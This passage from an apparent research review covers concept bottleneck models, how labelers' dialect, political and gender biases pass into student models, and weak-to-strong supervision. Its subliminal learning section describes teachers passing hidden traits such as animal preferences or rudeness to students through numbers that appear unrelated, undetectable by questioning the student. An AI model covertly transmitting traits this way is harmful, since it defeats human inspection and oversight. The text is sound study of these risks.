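A language model's concept list can be treated as a guess, then tested against data and revised. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) do this one concept at a time in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*. Their method, BC-LLM, keeps a list of concepts, usually 4 to 10, and predicts the answer from them with a simple formula (logistic regression).

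To begin, the language model writes short descriptive phrases for every example, such as "chronic kidney disease" for a hospital note, and proposes an initial list from the phrases that best predict the answer. Each later step removes one concept and splits the data at random, typically in half. On the first half, a statistical model finds the phrases that add most to the remaining concepts. The language model sees those phrases and proposes replacements, such as "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?", then labels the examples for them. The other half of the data determines whether a replacement goes in. In the basic version of the method, the probability of accepting it is

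$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y_{\text{rest}}\mid y_S,\ \text{new list},\ X)}{p(y_{\text{rest}}\mid y_S,\ \text{old list},\ X)}\right\},$$

where $X$ stands for the inputs, $y_S$ for the answers in the first half and $y_{\text{rest}}$ for those in the other. If the new list makes the held-out answers more likely, the method always accepts it. If it makes them half as likely, the chance is 50%, and if it makes them a thousand times less likely, the chance is 0.1%. Because slightly worse lists sometimes get in, a run produces a collection of lists, and the share that contain a concept indicates how well the data support it.

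The split lets the language model see some of the data but not all of it, which avoids two problems. If the model had seen no data, it would propose many useless concepts, and the search would be slow. If it had seen all the data, and its proposals were treated as conclusions from that data, the formula would accept every proposal, and the model's mistakes would go uncorrected.

Feng and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows, the long-run distribution of concept lists puts nearly all its probability on those that predict the answer best. Under some technical conditions, this holds even if the language model's proposals are poor or inconsistent. But "best" here means best at predicting the answer from the labels that the language model supplies. A proposed concept can be rejected because it doesn't fit the data, but the data can't show that the model labels "history of kidney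 disease" as a doctor would. The theorem also concerns the long run, while the experiments made only five passes through the list, from a favorable starting point.

Feng and colleagues divided CUB into 37 tasks, each requiring a model to distinguish bird species within one family, and didn't tell the language model that the answers were bird species. BC-LLM averaged 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.8% for a bottleneck that used CUB's human attributes and labels, and 55.5% for one that used Label-free CBM's 370 concepts, labeled by a language model. The intervals for the first two overlap heavily, and the human-attribute model relied on crowdworkers' noisy labels. The experiment is therefore better evidence for revising a concept list than for preferring an AI's categories to people's.

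In a hospital study, BC-LLM added four concepts from doctors' notes to an existing model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The model's AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.64, although the interval for the new figure, 0.58 to 0.70, includes the old one. Four clinicians rated each concept's relevance from 1 to 3. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, while the other methods' concepts averaged 2.1 or less. The clinicians were particularly interested in concepts the hospital could act on, such as whether a follow-up appointment was already scheduled. They rated only concepts that the methods had already chosen, so the ratings don't show which concepts a clinician would have listed but the model left out.

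### Taking concepts from a trained model

A vocabulary can also come from a network that already does the task well. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a black-box classifier, called the teacher, and a sparse autoencoder. The sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. AnyBottle selects the features that the task needs and only then names them.

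Each round finds the examples on which the current bottleneck differs most from the teacher, and the parts of those examples that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck. Dictionary features that are active there become candidates. Let $R$ be the part of the teacher's output that the current concepts fail to explain, and $\mathbf{c}_j$ the strength of feature $j$ on every example. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, a candidate's score is

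$$s_j = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{c}_j^{\top}R\rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{c}_j\rVert},$$

and the highest-scoring feature joins the bottleneck. In one run, the eleventh round added a feature for toothed chains, which helped with chainsaws, and the fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

AnyBottle matched its teacher on most of six image datasets, came within two points on dog breeds and skin lesions, and did better than the teacher on flowers. On five of the six, it used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier with access to the whole dictionary. On AG News, a collection of news articles, it reached 90.4% accuracy with about 94 concepts, the same accuracy as a classifier that used 31,477 features. It needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its own final accuracy on skin lesions, compared with 27 or fewer on three of the general image datasets.

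An AI agent then names the selected features. It can generate or edit images to test a guess, for example by changing an object's color while keeping its shape, rather than just look for the closest phrase. This would take too many resources for a whole dictionary but is feasible for a few dozen concepts. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the names, and say that verifying the agent's work remains an open problem. De Santis and colleagues, who also extract features before naming them, highlighted the relevant part of each image for GPT-4.1, and the highlighting probably led it to misname some mole features after skin tones.

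Stammer and colleagues also warn that their method selects concepts for agreement with the teacher, "not for being correct". If a teacher recognizes chainsaws by the gloves of the people holding them, the method will look for a feature that captures gloves. They argue that such a shortcut is easier to notice among a few dozen concepts than among thousands. This is plausible, but a reader would still need an accurate name for the feature. The method also can't select anything missing from the dictionary, even if the teacher depends on it.

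### Whether human words fit at all

Naming comes last in AnyBottle, and the agent has to use ordinary language to describe whatever the network learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, doubt that this can work well. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where both seem to have the same concept. Their example is a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers found in a language model in 2017. Its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, so the name was reasonable, but it also encouraged people to assume that the neuron matched the human idea of sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would use a new word, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, as a reminder that the differences are still unknown.

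They also show that new words can work in the other direction. They added words to a language model's vocabulary and trained the words' meanings on examples of preferred answers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One new word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another controlled their variety.

Hewitt and colleagues largely accept the objection that existing words are enough, since a long description can express what a single word can't. They reply that long descriptions are too clumsy to reason with, just as conversation would be difficult if we had to define "house" every time we mentioned one. This makes their claim weaker than the title suggests, because the problem becomes one of convenience. Long descriptions are still a serious problem for concept bottlenecks, because the standard filter deletes any concept longer than 30 characters. It would delete a careful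 description of an unfamiliar pattern but keep a short, misleading name.

Another objection is that the gap will close as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect the opposite once machines outperform people, and cite AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any human player. Researchers extracted some of its unfamiliar concepts and taught them to four grandmasters. That is good evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts, but all four had won world championship titles, and Hewitt and colleagues stress that a new concept has to be within the learner's reach. A patient reading an explanation of a diagnosis has much less background knowledge, so a model limited to familiar concepts may be more useful to them, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

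## Experiments that trace a labeler's bias into the student

A student trained with a good vocabulary and mostly correct labels can still be biased against a group of people if the labeler's errors fall mainly on that group. To trace this bias to the labeler, researchers have to measure it in both the labeler and the student. They also have to measure it in a second student trained on other labels, because the training examples themselves might be the cause. Few experiments include all three measurements, and only one of the experiments described here, on gender in photographs of everyday activities, uses a concept bottleneck.

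### Dialect and political bias

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that classifiers learn the dialect bias of human labelers. The classifiers became up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English.

AI labelers have a similar bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compares how 19 language models rate African American English and Standard American English. Eighteen rated speakers of African American English as more toxic, with an average difference of 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sixteen rated them as less intelligent, with an average difference of 0.179. These figures are for labelers only, but *How AI Fails* (2025) measures a student, the classifier toxic-bert, which was trained on comments labeled by people. Its average toxicity score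 was 0.279 for a sample of 10,000 texts in African American English and 0.148 for a sample in Standard American English, although the texts may also have differed in content.

No published study seems to have measured dialect bias in both an AI labeler and its student, and the labeler's bias alone doesn't determine the student's. Suppose a labeler wrongly flags 60% of harmless tweets that contain a certain slang word, and no other harmless tweets. If the word appears in a third of harmless tweets in one dialect and 5% in another, the labeler flags 20% of harmless tweets in the first dialect and 3% in the second. A student that learns the labeler's flagging rates exactly and uses a cutoff of 0.5 flags every tweet with the word. It therefore flags 33% and 5%, and the gap between dialects grows from 17 points to 28. If the labeler had flagged only 40% of the harmless tweets with the word, the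 student would flag none of them.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring result in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. Across four labeling tasks, language models did not disagree substantially more with human labelers from some demographic groups than with those from others. The choice of model, the prompt and the amount of disagreement among people mattered far more. This is compatible with the dialect results, because if labelers from every group judge a dialect too harshly, a model can agree with all of them equally well and still be biased against the people who write in it.

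For politics, too, most of the evidence is about labelers. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tests three language models on six tasks. Some models avoided harmful labels and others overused them, but all the models tested on political stance labeled strong opinions as more neutral than they were.

Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, trained a student to make a politically sensitive judgment about whether a news sentence uses loaded wording. Three language models labeled the training sentences by majority vote. The student was RoBERTa, a much smaller language model. For comparison, the researchers trained a second RoBERTa on about 3,000 sentences labeled by people. They scored all the models against human labels using a correlation that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The three labelers scored between 0.57 and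 0.61, their majority vote 0.64, the student 0.66 and the human-trained model 0.68.

The student was therefore slightly more accurate than its labelers, but it seems to have kept part of their tendency to flag sentences. The published precision and recall imply that for every 100 sentences people flagged, the majority vote flagged 97, the student 93 and the human-trained model 84. The student and the human-trained model were trained on different sentences, which could explain part of the difference between them.

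Horych and colleagues also replaced one minority group with another in test sentences, which should not change the answer. The student passed 85.2% of these tests, and the model trained on human labels passed 89.5%. The researchers didn't give the labelers this test, so it isn't clear whether the student inherited the weakness from them.

The researchers balanced the training data to guard against political bias, so that half the sentences from each of five political positions, from left to right, were labeled "biased." This keeps the student from learning that one side usually writes loaded sentences, but it doesn't correct individual labels. The labelers could flag harmless sentences from one side and overlook loaded ones from the other, and the totals would still be equal. The researchers didn't report errors by political position for either the labelers or the student.

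### Students that exaggerate their teacher's shortcuts

Distillation experiments compare the two models more directly. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's output scores, which convey more than yes-or-no labels. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, tested distillation on two image datasets and two text datasets with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, for example, most water birds appear in front of water, so a model can do well by looking at the background. They measured reliance on a shortcut as the drop in performance on examples where the shortcut fails.

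Students often relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did, especially when the student was much smaller. A more capable teacher didn't reliably help. In models without protection against shortcuts, switching the smallest student to a larger teacher increased the drop from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Some students did better than their teachers on the difficult examples. Students close to their teachers in size copied them most faithfully.

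Small students may rely on shortcuts regardless of their teacher, so Cheng and colleagues also trained models of the same size without one. These models did worse than the taught students on ordinary examples and about equally well on difficult ones. The teacher therefore widened the gap between ordinary and difficult examples mainly by improving performance on the ordinary ones. None of these models had a concept bottleneck, but a student that learns continuous concept scores from CLIP is trained in a similar way.

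*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) reports lower accuracy and unstable predictions in small text classifiers trained on a language model's labels. The problems were worst in complex tasks and rare classes, and filtering the labels and combining several models helped only partly. The weakness on rare classes could matter for a bottleneck with a long vocabulary, since most of its concepts are rare.

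Mixing in true labels should weaken an inherited bias, and a formal result in *PCoreSet* (2025) indicates by how much. If a vision-language teacher's predictions for some images cluster around $\mu$, and training gives weight $\lambda$ to the true answer $e$, the student's predictions cluster around

$$\hat{\mu} = \lambda e + (1-\lambda)\mu.$$

To apply this to text, suppose a labeler gives a group of harmless tweets an average toxicity of 0.7 when the true value is 0. The student's scores then center on 0.56 if $\lambda$ is 0.2, and on 0.49, just below a cutoff of 0.5, if $\lambda$ is 0.3. This calculation assumes that someone has supplied true labels for those tweets, so a few expert labels on other tweets wouldn't necessarily help.

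### How a bottleneck can expose a bias or hide it

A concept bottleneck adds a place to look for inherited bias, the weights of its final layer. Suppose a moderation model has the concepts "insult" and "African American English", and the labeler marks both correctly. The same labeler also decides which messages are toxic, and those labels are biased against the dialect. Training might produce

$$P(\text{toxic}) = \sigma(-2 + 4\cdot\text{insult} + 1.5\cdot\text{dialect}),$$

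where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A friendly message then has a 12% probability of being toxic in Standard American English and a 38% probability in African American English. The weight of 1.5 exposes the reason, and setting it to zero brings both figures to 12%.

Now suppose the vocabulary has no dialect concept, and the labeler wrongly marks "insult" in 5% of friendly messages in Standard American English and 30% of those in African American English. An ideal student that can recognize the dialect gives these messages insult scores of 0.05 and 0.30. With the same weight of 4 on "insult", the model gives them toxicity probabilities of 14% and 31%. The weight looks reasonable because insults should count toward toxicity. The bias is in the "insult" scores, and finding it would require people to check them separately for each dialect.

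In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) looked for gender bias in a real concept bottleneck model. They used 20,792 photographs of people in 200 activities, such as frying or pedaling. GPT-3 wrote the concepts and CLIP scored them, so they trained only the final layer, which predicts the activity.

Their measure, bias amplification, is how much better the predicted activities reveal a person's gender than the true activities do. For a fair comparison, the researchers first add random errors to the true activities until both sets are equally accurate.

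| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP choosing the activity directly | 30.7% | 7.1% |
| Classifier on CLIP's image features, without concepts | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Concept bottleneck | 41.5% | 8.2% |
| Bottleneck limited to each image's strongest concepts | 43.4% | 7.8% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 42.7% | 6.3% |

Training raised the bias from 7.1% in the labeler to 8.2% in the bottleneck. The increase may come from the training photographs rather than from CLIP, because in a typical activity about 62% of the people photographed were of the more common gender. The concepts lowered the bias by only half a percentage point compared with a classifier that didn't use them.

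To see which concepts carried information about gender, Tong and colleagues trained the final layer to predict gender instead of the activity. The ten strongest concepts for men included "a necktie" and "a surgeon", and those for women included "a blouse" and "a nurse". A reader could recognize these as related to gender, but the lists also included "clay" for men and "a goal" for women. Perhaps men handled clay more often in these photographs, or CLIP's "clay" score responds to something else about pictures of men. Finding out would require checking the photographs for clay.

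Deleting the suspicious concepts and retraining the final layer didn't make the model fairer, probably because it could recover the same information from the remaining concepts. Setting the 50 most gendered concepts to zero in the finished model, without retraining, lowered the bias by 0.5 points and accuracy by about 0.6.

Many concepts can carry such information. For a photograph of someone frying food, the model used 332 concepts, and the 307 smallest contributions added up to about as much as the eight largest.

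Adversarial training reduced the bias most. A second network learns to infer gender from the model's predictions, and the model learns to make that network less accurate. The method requires gender labels, so it works only against a bias that someone already suspects.

### Subliminal learning

A person can check a labeler's "insult" labels against the messages because the labels are about insults. But *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can also pass on a trait through data that appears unrelated to that trait.

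In their best-known experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a language model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They removed any answer that mentioned the animal, then trained a second model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named the teacher's choice more often. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes students that even answered in character, with lines like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The shift in preference was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Cloud and colleagues also found it in the open model Qwen 2.5 7B, and other researchers have since found it in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

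The teacher and student normally have to start from the same base model. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), even shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the signal. So the numbers don't seem to contain a code for "cat" that any model could read.

Cloud and colleagues' theorem explains why a shared start matters. Let the student have the base model's weights and the teacher those weights plus a small change $\Delta$. The matrix $J$ describes how the outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in the weights, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One gradient step toward the teacher's outputs, with squared error and step size $\eta$, changes the student's weights by

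$$s = \eta J^{\top}J\Delta, \qquad \Delta\cdot s = \eta\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher overall, and it moves closer unless the teacher's change has no effect on these outputs. For example, in a model with two weights, if $J = (1, 2)$ and $\Delta = (3, -1)$, then $J\Delta = 1$ and the step is $s = \eta(1, 2)$. The second weight moves in the wrong direction, but $\Delta\cdot s = \eta(3-2)$, which is positive. The argument holds even if the training inputs have nothing to do with cats, but it requires both models to have the same $J$, which they don't if they start from different weights.

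The theorem covers a single small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps may go in other directions, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared start. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested training over multiple steps with a network that recognizes handwritten digits. In this setup, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also describes, the teacher has extra outputs that stand for no digit. A student with the same starting weights learns to match only those outputs, on images such as random noise, but still learns something about recognizing digits. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's steps stayed weakly aligned with this trait, digit recognition, throughout training and that the alignment helped cause the transfer. A proposed countermeasure weakened the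 alignment but didn't stop the student from acquiring the trait.

The effect may not be general in language models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. Many replications use LoRA, including the one in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which trains Qwen and Gemma students on 10,000 lists of numbers. But LoRA can't explain the digit experiment, because that network was trained without it.

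One replication, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), is especially relevant to concept scores for images. Its students train on number lists from teachers with traits such as a love of owls or of the color crimson. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representation of unrelated images moved toward the trait. This happened even when teachers were instructed to hate the thing instead of love it. Students of teachers that hated crimson named it as their favorite only 3% of the time, compared with 65% for students of teachers that loved it, but their image representations shifted by a similar amount. A bottleneck built on such a student might overestimate "crimson" in every photograph, and asking the student about its preferences wouldn't reveal the bias.

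Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's. Testing only for the labeler's exact trait may therefore miss a bias the student learned.

### When labels or scores are the only channel

In these experiments, the student copies either numbers that the teacher wrote or the teacher's raw outputs. A concept labeler usually supplies only a yes or no about an example that someone else wrote. Two studies from 2026 come closer to this kind of labeling, though neither uses a concept bottleneck.

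Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a neutral student write five lists of numbers for each request. The labeler was a second copy of the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B, instructed to love a certain animal. The researchers calculated how much more probable each list became under those instructions than under neutral ones. They marked the list with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected, then trained the student on these pairs. The table shows how much the student's preference for the animal changed compared with a control, in points on the study's own measure.

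| Animal | Student copies a biased teacher's numbers | Student learns from the labeler's choices | Same choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +6.5 | +5.5 | −7.9 |
| Lion | +1.4 | +9.5 | −3.7 |
| Panda | +4.6 | +0.3 | −1.1 |

The reversed choices are a good check because they use the same lists and change only which one is labeled "preferred". For cats and lions, the labels alone clearly moved the student in both directions. The result for pandas was too weak to be much evidence. The researchers don't report the labeler's own preference on this measure, so we can't tell from the table whether training shrank or enlarged it.

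Choosing a best and a worst list out of five allows 20 combinations, so each example can carry up to 4.3 bits, rather than the one bit that Magistrali and colleagues describe. Subtracting the neutral score also isolates the bias in a way that ordinary labeling would not. When the researchers instead asked the labeler which of two lists it preferred, transfer was weaker. Successful transfer would mean that students trained on the labeler's choices favored the animal more than students trained on the reversed choices did on over 50% of questions. With a labeler biased only by its instructions, this happened on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Asking a model whether a concept is present is more like asking which list it prefers than like the first procedure.

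In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), students with one to two billion parameters wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables. A labeler built from the same base model, and biased toward one animal, scored the lists in groups of eight. Kim and Choi compared each student with a twin whose labeler was biased toward a different animal, rather than subtracting a neutral score. They tried 48 combinations of student, animals, type of list and way of biasing the labeler. After excluding two, they found that the bias transferred to the student in 17 of the remaining 46.

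The effects were very small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the student's answers hardly ever changed. The cause is well established, however, because the transfer disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the score on which the two labelers differed. In two combinations, replacing the scores with ranks made no detectable difference, so the order of the scores was enough to transfer the preference.

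Labelers gave higher scores to syllables that shared letters with their animal's name, and the labelers for each animal slightly preferred either larger or smaller numbers, so the signal was also less mysterious than the word "subliminal" suggests. A labeler that favors rude answers can pass on its preference in the same way. Kim and Choi tried 12 combinations with traits such as rudeness and harshness. They found transfer at some point in training in seven and a change in the student's answers in four. By the end of training, however, the student had moved away from the labeler's preference in two.

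Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the labeler came from a different model family or was a larger, eight-billion-parameter model. Those labelers' scores still reflected the animal, but they favored different lists from those that would have changed the student. This is mildly reassuring for image bottlenecks, where CLIP often labels photographs for a network of different origin. The risk is greater when a language model learns concepts from labels written by a closely related model.

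Choosing a labeler from another family should therefore reduce subliminal transfer, but it would do little about ordinary bias in the labels, which a student can learn regardless of its starting weights. Because 18 of 19 language models rated speakers of African American English as more toxic, switching labelers would usually leave that bias in place.

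## Weak-to-strong experiments

A student can inherit its labeler's bias, but it can also become more accurate than its labeler. In theory, this happens when random errors average out or when the student is too simple to copy a systematic error. The student may also have already learned more than the labeler in earlier training. Weak-to-strong training tests this last possibility by training a more capable model on a less capable one's labels. Most concept bottlenecks have a large labeler and a smaller student, but Guide Labs' 8-billion-parameter language model learned its concepts from a 0.6-billion-parameter labeler.

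### How much of the gap students recover

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the people. They trained the small model on true labels and had it label new examples, then trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on true labels, which gave a ceiling for comparison. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

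$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{labeler}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{labeler}}.$$

If the labeler is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 15 of 30 points, or half the gap. A value of zero means the student is no better than its labeler, and a negative value means it is worse.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
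| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak labelers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest labelers, sometimes over 40% when labeler and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% |
| ImageNet photographs | 42% and 58% for two students |

On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. On chess, larger students recovered less of the gap from the same labeler. Results were weakest on predicting which replies people prefer, the task most like judging a text's tone.

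The ImageNet test is the closest to a concept bottleneck for images. The students were DINO networks, and Burns and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of their frozen features. The labeler, an old network called AlexNet, classified 56.6% of photographs correctly. The larger student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. Because DINO had learned from images without any labels, this result also answers a possible objection to the language results, that language models may have already learned the answers to similar tasks from the large amount of human writing in their training data.

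### Why a student can be right when its labels are wrong

Burns and colleagues suggest that the labels mostly show the student which of its existing concepts to use. If the student already represents the difference between a positive and a negative review, that difference explains most of the labels. To copy the labeler's mistakes as well, the student would have to learn a second, less familiar pattern. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that something similar is possible in a simple model, where the student learns the easy features of a task from the labeler and gets the hard ones from its own pretraining.

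Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. Larger students agreed with the labeler's errors less often than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues also made sets of equally accurate labels with different errors. Students easily outperformed the labels when the errors were random, but hardly improved on them when the students' features included everything the labeler had used, which allowed perfect imitation.

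In the most extreme test, they added the labeler's answer to every prompt, as a remark that the speaker thought the answer was correct or incorrect. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. The true concept was as familiar to the student as before, but the labeler had become easier to imitate. Concept labels may have the same problem when the labeler sees an image's class, because a student that recognizes the class can easily imitate any errors that depend on it.

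More training can also undo the benefit. When the labeler was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires true labels. With unlimited labels, an ideal student trained with cross-entropy reproduces the labeler's probabilities. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) instead examines a student that has the same capacity as its labeler but too few examples to reproduce it exactly.

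Another explanation is that a student that treats similar examples alike can't copy all of its labeler's mistakes. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) used a crude labeler for film reviews. It marked a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise left it unlabeled. This rule wrongly labels "an incredible waste of time" positive, but correctly labels "a horrible waste of time" negative. A student that gives both paraphrases the same answer can't copy the first label without getting the second review wrong.

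The student was a linear classifier on sentence embeddings. On negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% over five training runs. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student up to 35%. Lang and colleagues had measured how well the wrongly labeled reviews connected to correctly labeled ones through paraphrases, and found a stronger connection for negative reviews (0.85) than for positive ones (0.50). The same student can therefore correct its labeler on one half of a concept but not the other.

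The student also did much better than guessing on reviews that the rule left unlabeled, with errors of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones. But the result depends on how the student represents text. A student that only counts words could fit the labels perfectly by giving weight to "incredible" and "horrible" alone, and it would repeat each of the rule's mistakes.

### What disagreement with the labeler is worth

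Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, connect a student's improvement to how much it disagrees with its labeler. Let $d(f,g)$ be the average squared difference between two functions' scores. Write $w$ for the labeler, $s$ for the student and $t$ for the truth. Their theorem states that

$$d(s,t) \le d(w,t) - d(s,w).$$

In words, the student's error is at most the labeler's error minus the disagreement between them. The proof is geometric. Training picks $s$, the function closest to the labeler $w$ among those the student can represent. If the set of those functions is convex (any weighted average of two members is also a member) and contains the truth $t$, the lines from $s$ to $w$ and from $s$ to $t$ meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

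The labeler that gets 10% of ordinary photographs and 90% of backlit ones wrong has a squared error of 0.26 when a fifth of the photographs are backlit. A student that can't recognize backlighting assigns stripes a probability of 0.74 for striped wings and 0.26 for plain wings. Its disagreement with the labels is 0.19, and its error against the truth is 0.07, which is the labeler's error minus the disagreement. A student that recognizes backlighting can fit the labels more closely, so its disagreement is lower, at 0.09, and its error is higher, at 0.17. A student that memorizes the labels has no disagreement with them and is no more accurate than the labeler.

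The assumptions are demanding. The set is convex if training changes only a final linear layer, but usually not if it changes a whole network. The student must also be able to represent the truth. If its best approximation has a squared distance of $\varepsilon$ from the truth, the bound loosens in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so even a squared distance of 0.01 could add on the order of 0.1 and cancel the guaranteed gain. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to cross-entropy, the usual concept loss, again for convex sets.

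Later work shows that the gain can vary widely. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study idealized networks in which the student's error can scale as the square of the labeler's, so halving the labeler's error would cut the student's to a quarter. With other targets and stopping times, the improvement can follow a different pattern or disappear. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a student can filter out noise in the labeler's outputs, but is limited by anything the labeler is structurally unable to represent. To match the labels, the student then discards information it could have learned.

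### When recovery fails

In Burns and colleagues' main experiments, the labeler worked on the kind of data it had trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues trained labelers on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then had them label versions with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than its labeler. Concept labelers often work on unfamiliar images, such as medical scans or the synthetic shapes that CLIP and LLaVA labeled so badly. Jeon and colleagues got better results by training the student on labels from several labelers and learning how much weight to give each. The best labeler usually received the most weight, even though the student had no true labels.

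The mix of examples can also limit the student's gains. Suppose cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, with a minority of exceptions. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, compare the minority's share of the labeler's training data with its share of the data the labeler labels for the student. In their mathematical model, the student always outperforms the labeler if the two shares are equal and there are enough labels. If the shares differ, the student can fail to outperform the labeler even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped in their experiments, which included Waterbirds.

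Burns and colleagues also tried adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest labeler and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term was slightly harmful when labeler and student were closer in size. *Trust Functions* (2026) treats the problem as deciding which labels to trust, and notes that confidently wrong labels can destabilize training when the data change.

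The largest recent improvement came from AI agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a labeler with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code, while the second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the results on code worse. In Anthropic's production training, a method the agents devised improved Claude Sonnet 4 by half a point, which was within the noise.

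That last method is relevant to concept labels because it estimates, for each input, how often the labeler detects a property and how often it raises a false alarm. Labels alone can't determine those rates, so the method also uses the larger model's own opinion. Suppose this model initially gives a text a 20% chance of being polite, and the labeler marks it polite. If the labeler says yes to 95% of polite texts and 5% of others, Bayes' rule raises the chance to 83%. If the rates are 60% and 40%, the chance rises only to 27%:

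$$\frac{0.2\times 0.6}{0.2\times 0.6 + 0.8\times 0.4} \approx 0.27.$$

When the labeler seems unreliable, the corrected label is therefore close to the student's own prediction. This is an improvement if the student's concept is the intended one. Wen and colleagues could check this because their agents could submit predictions any number of times to a server, which compared them with true labels and returned the gap recovered. The true labels never entered training directly, but they guided the choice of method. Someone training a student on concepts without reference labels would not have this score.

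### Errors that labeler and student share

A student can't use its own knowledge to correct a labeler if it would make the same mistake. To measure shared errors, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a formula that allows for chance:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, $k$ is 0.5, and they are both wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of the 1% expected by chance. Goel and colleagues' measure also uses the models' probabilities and distinguishes between different wrong answers.

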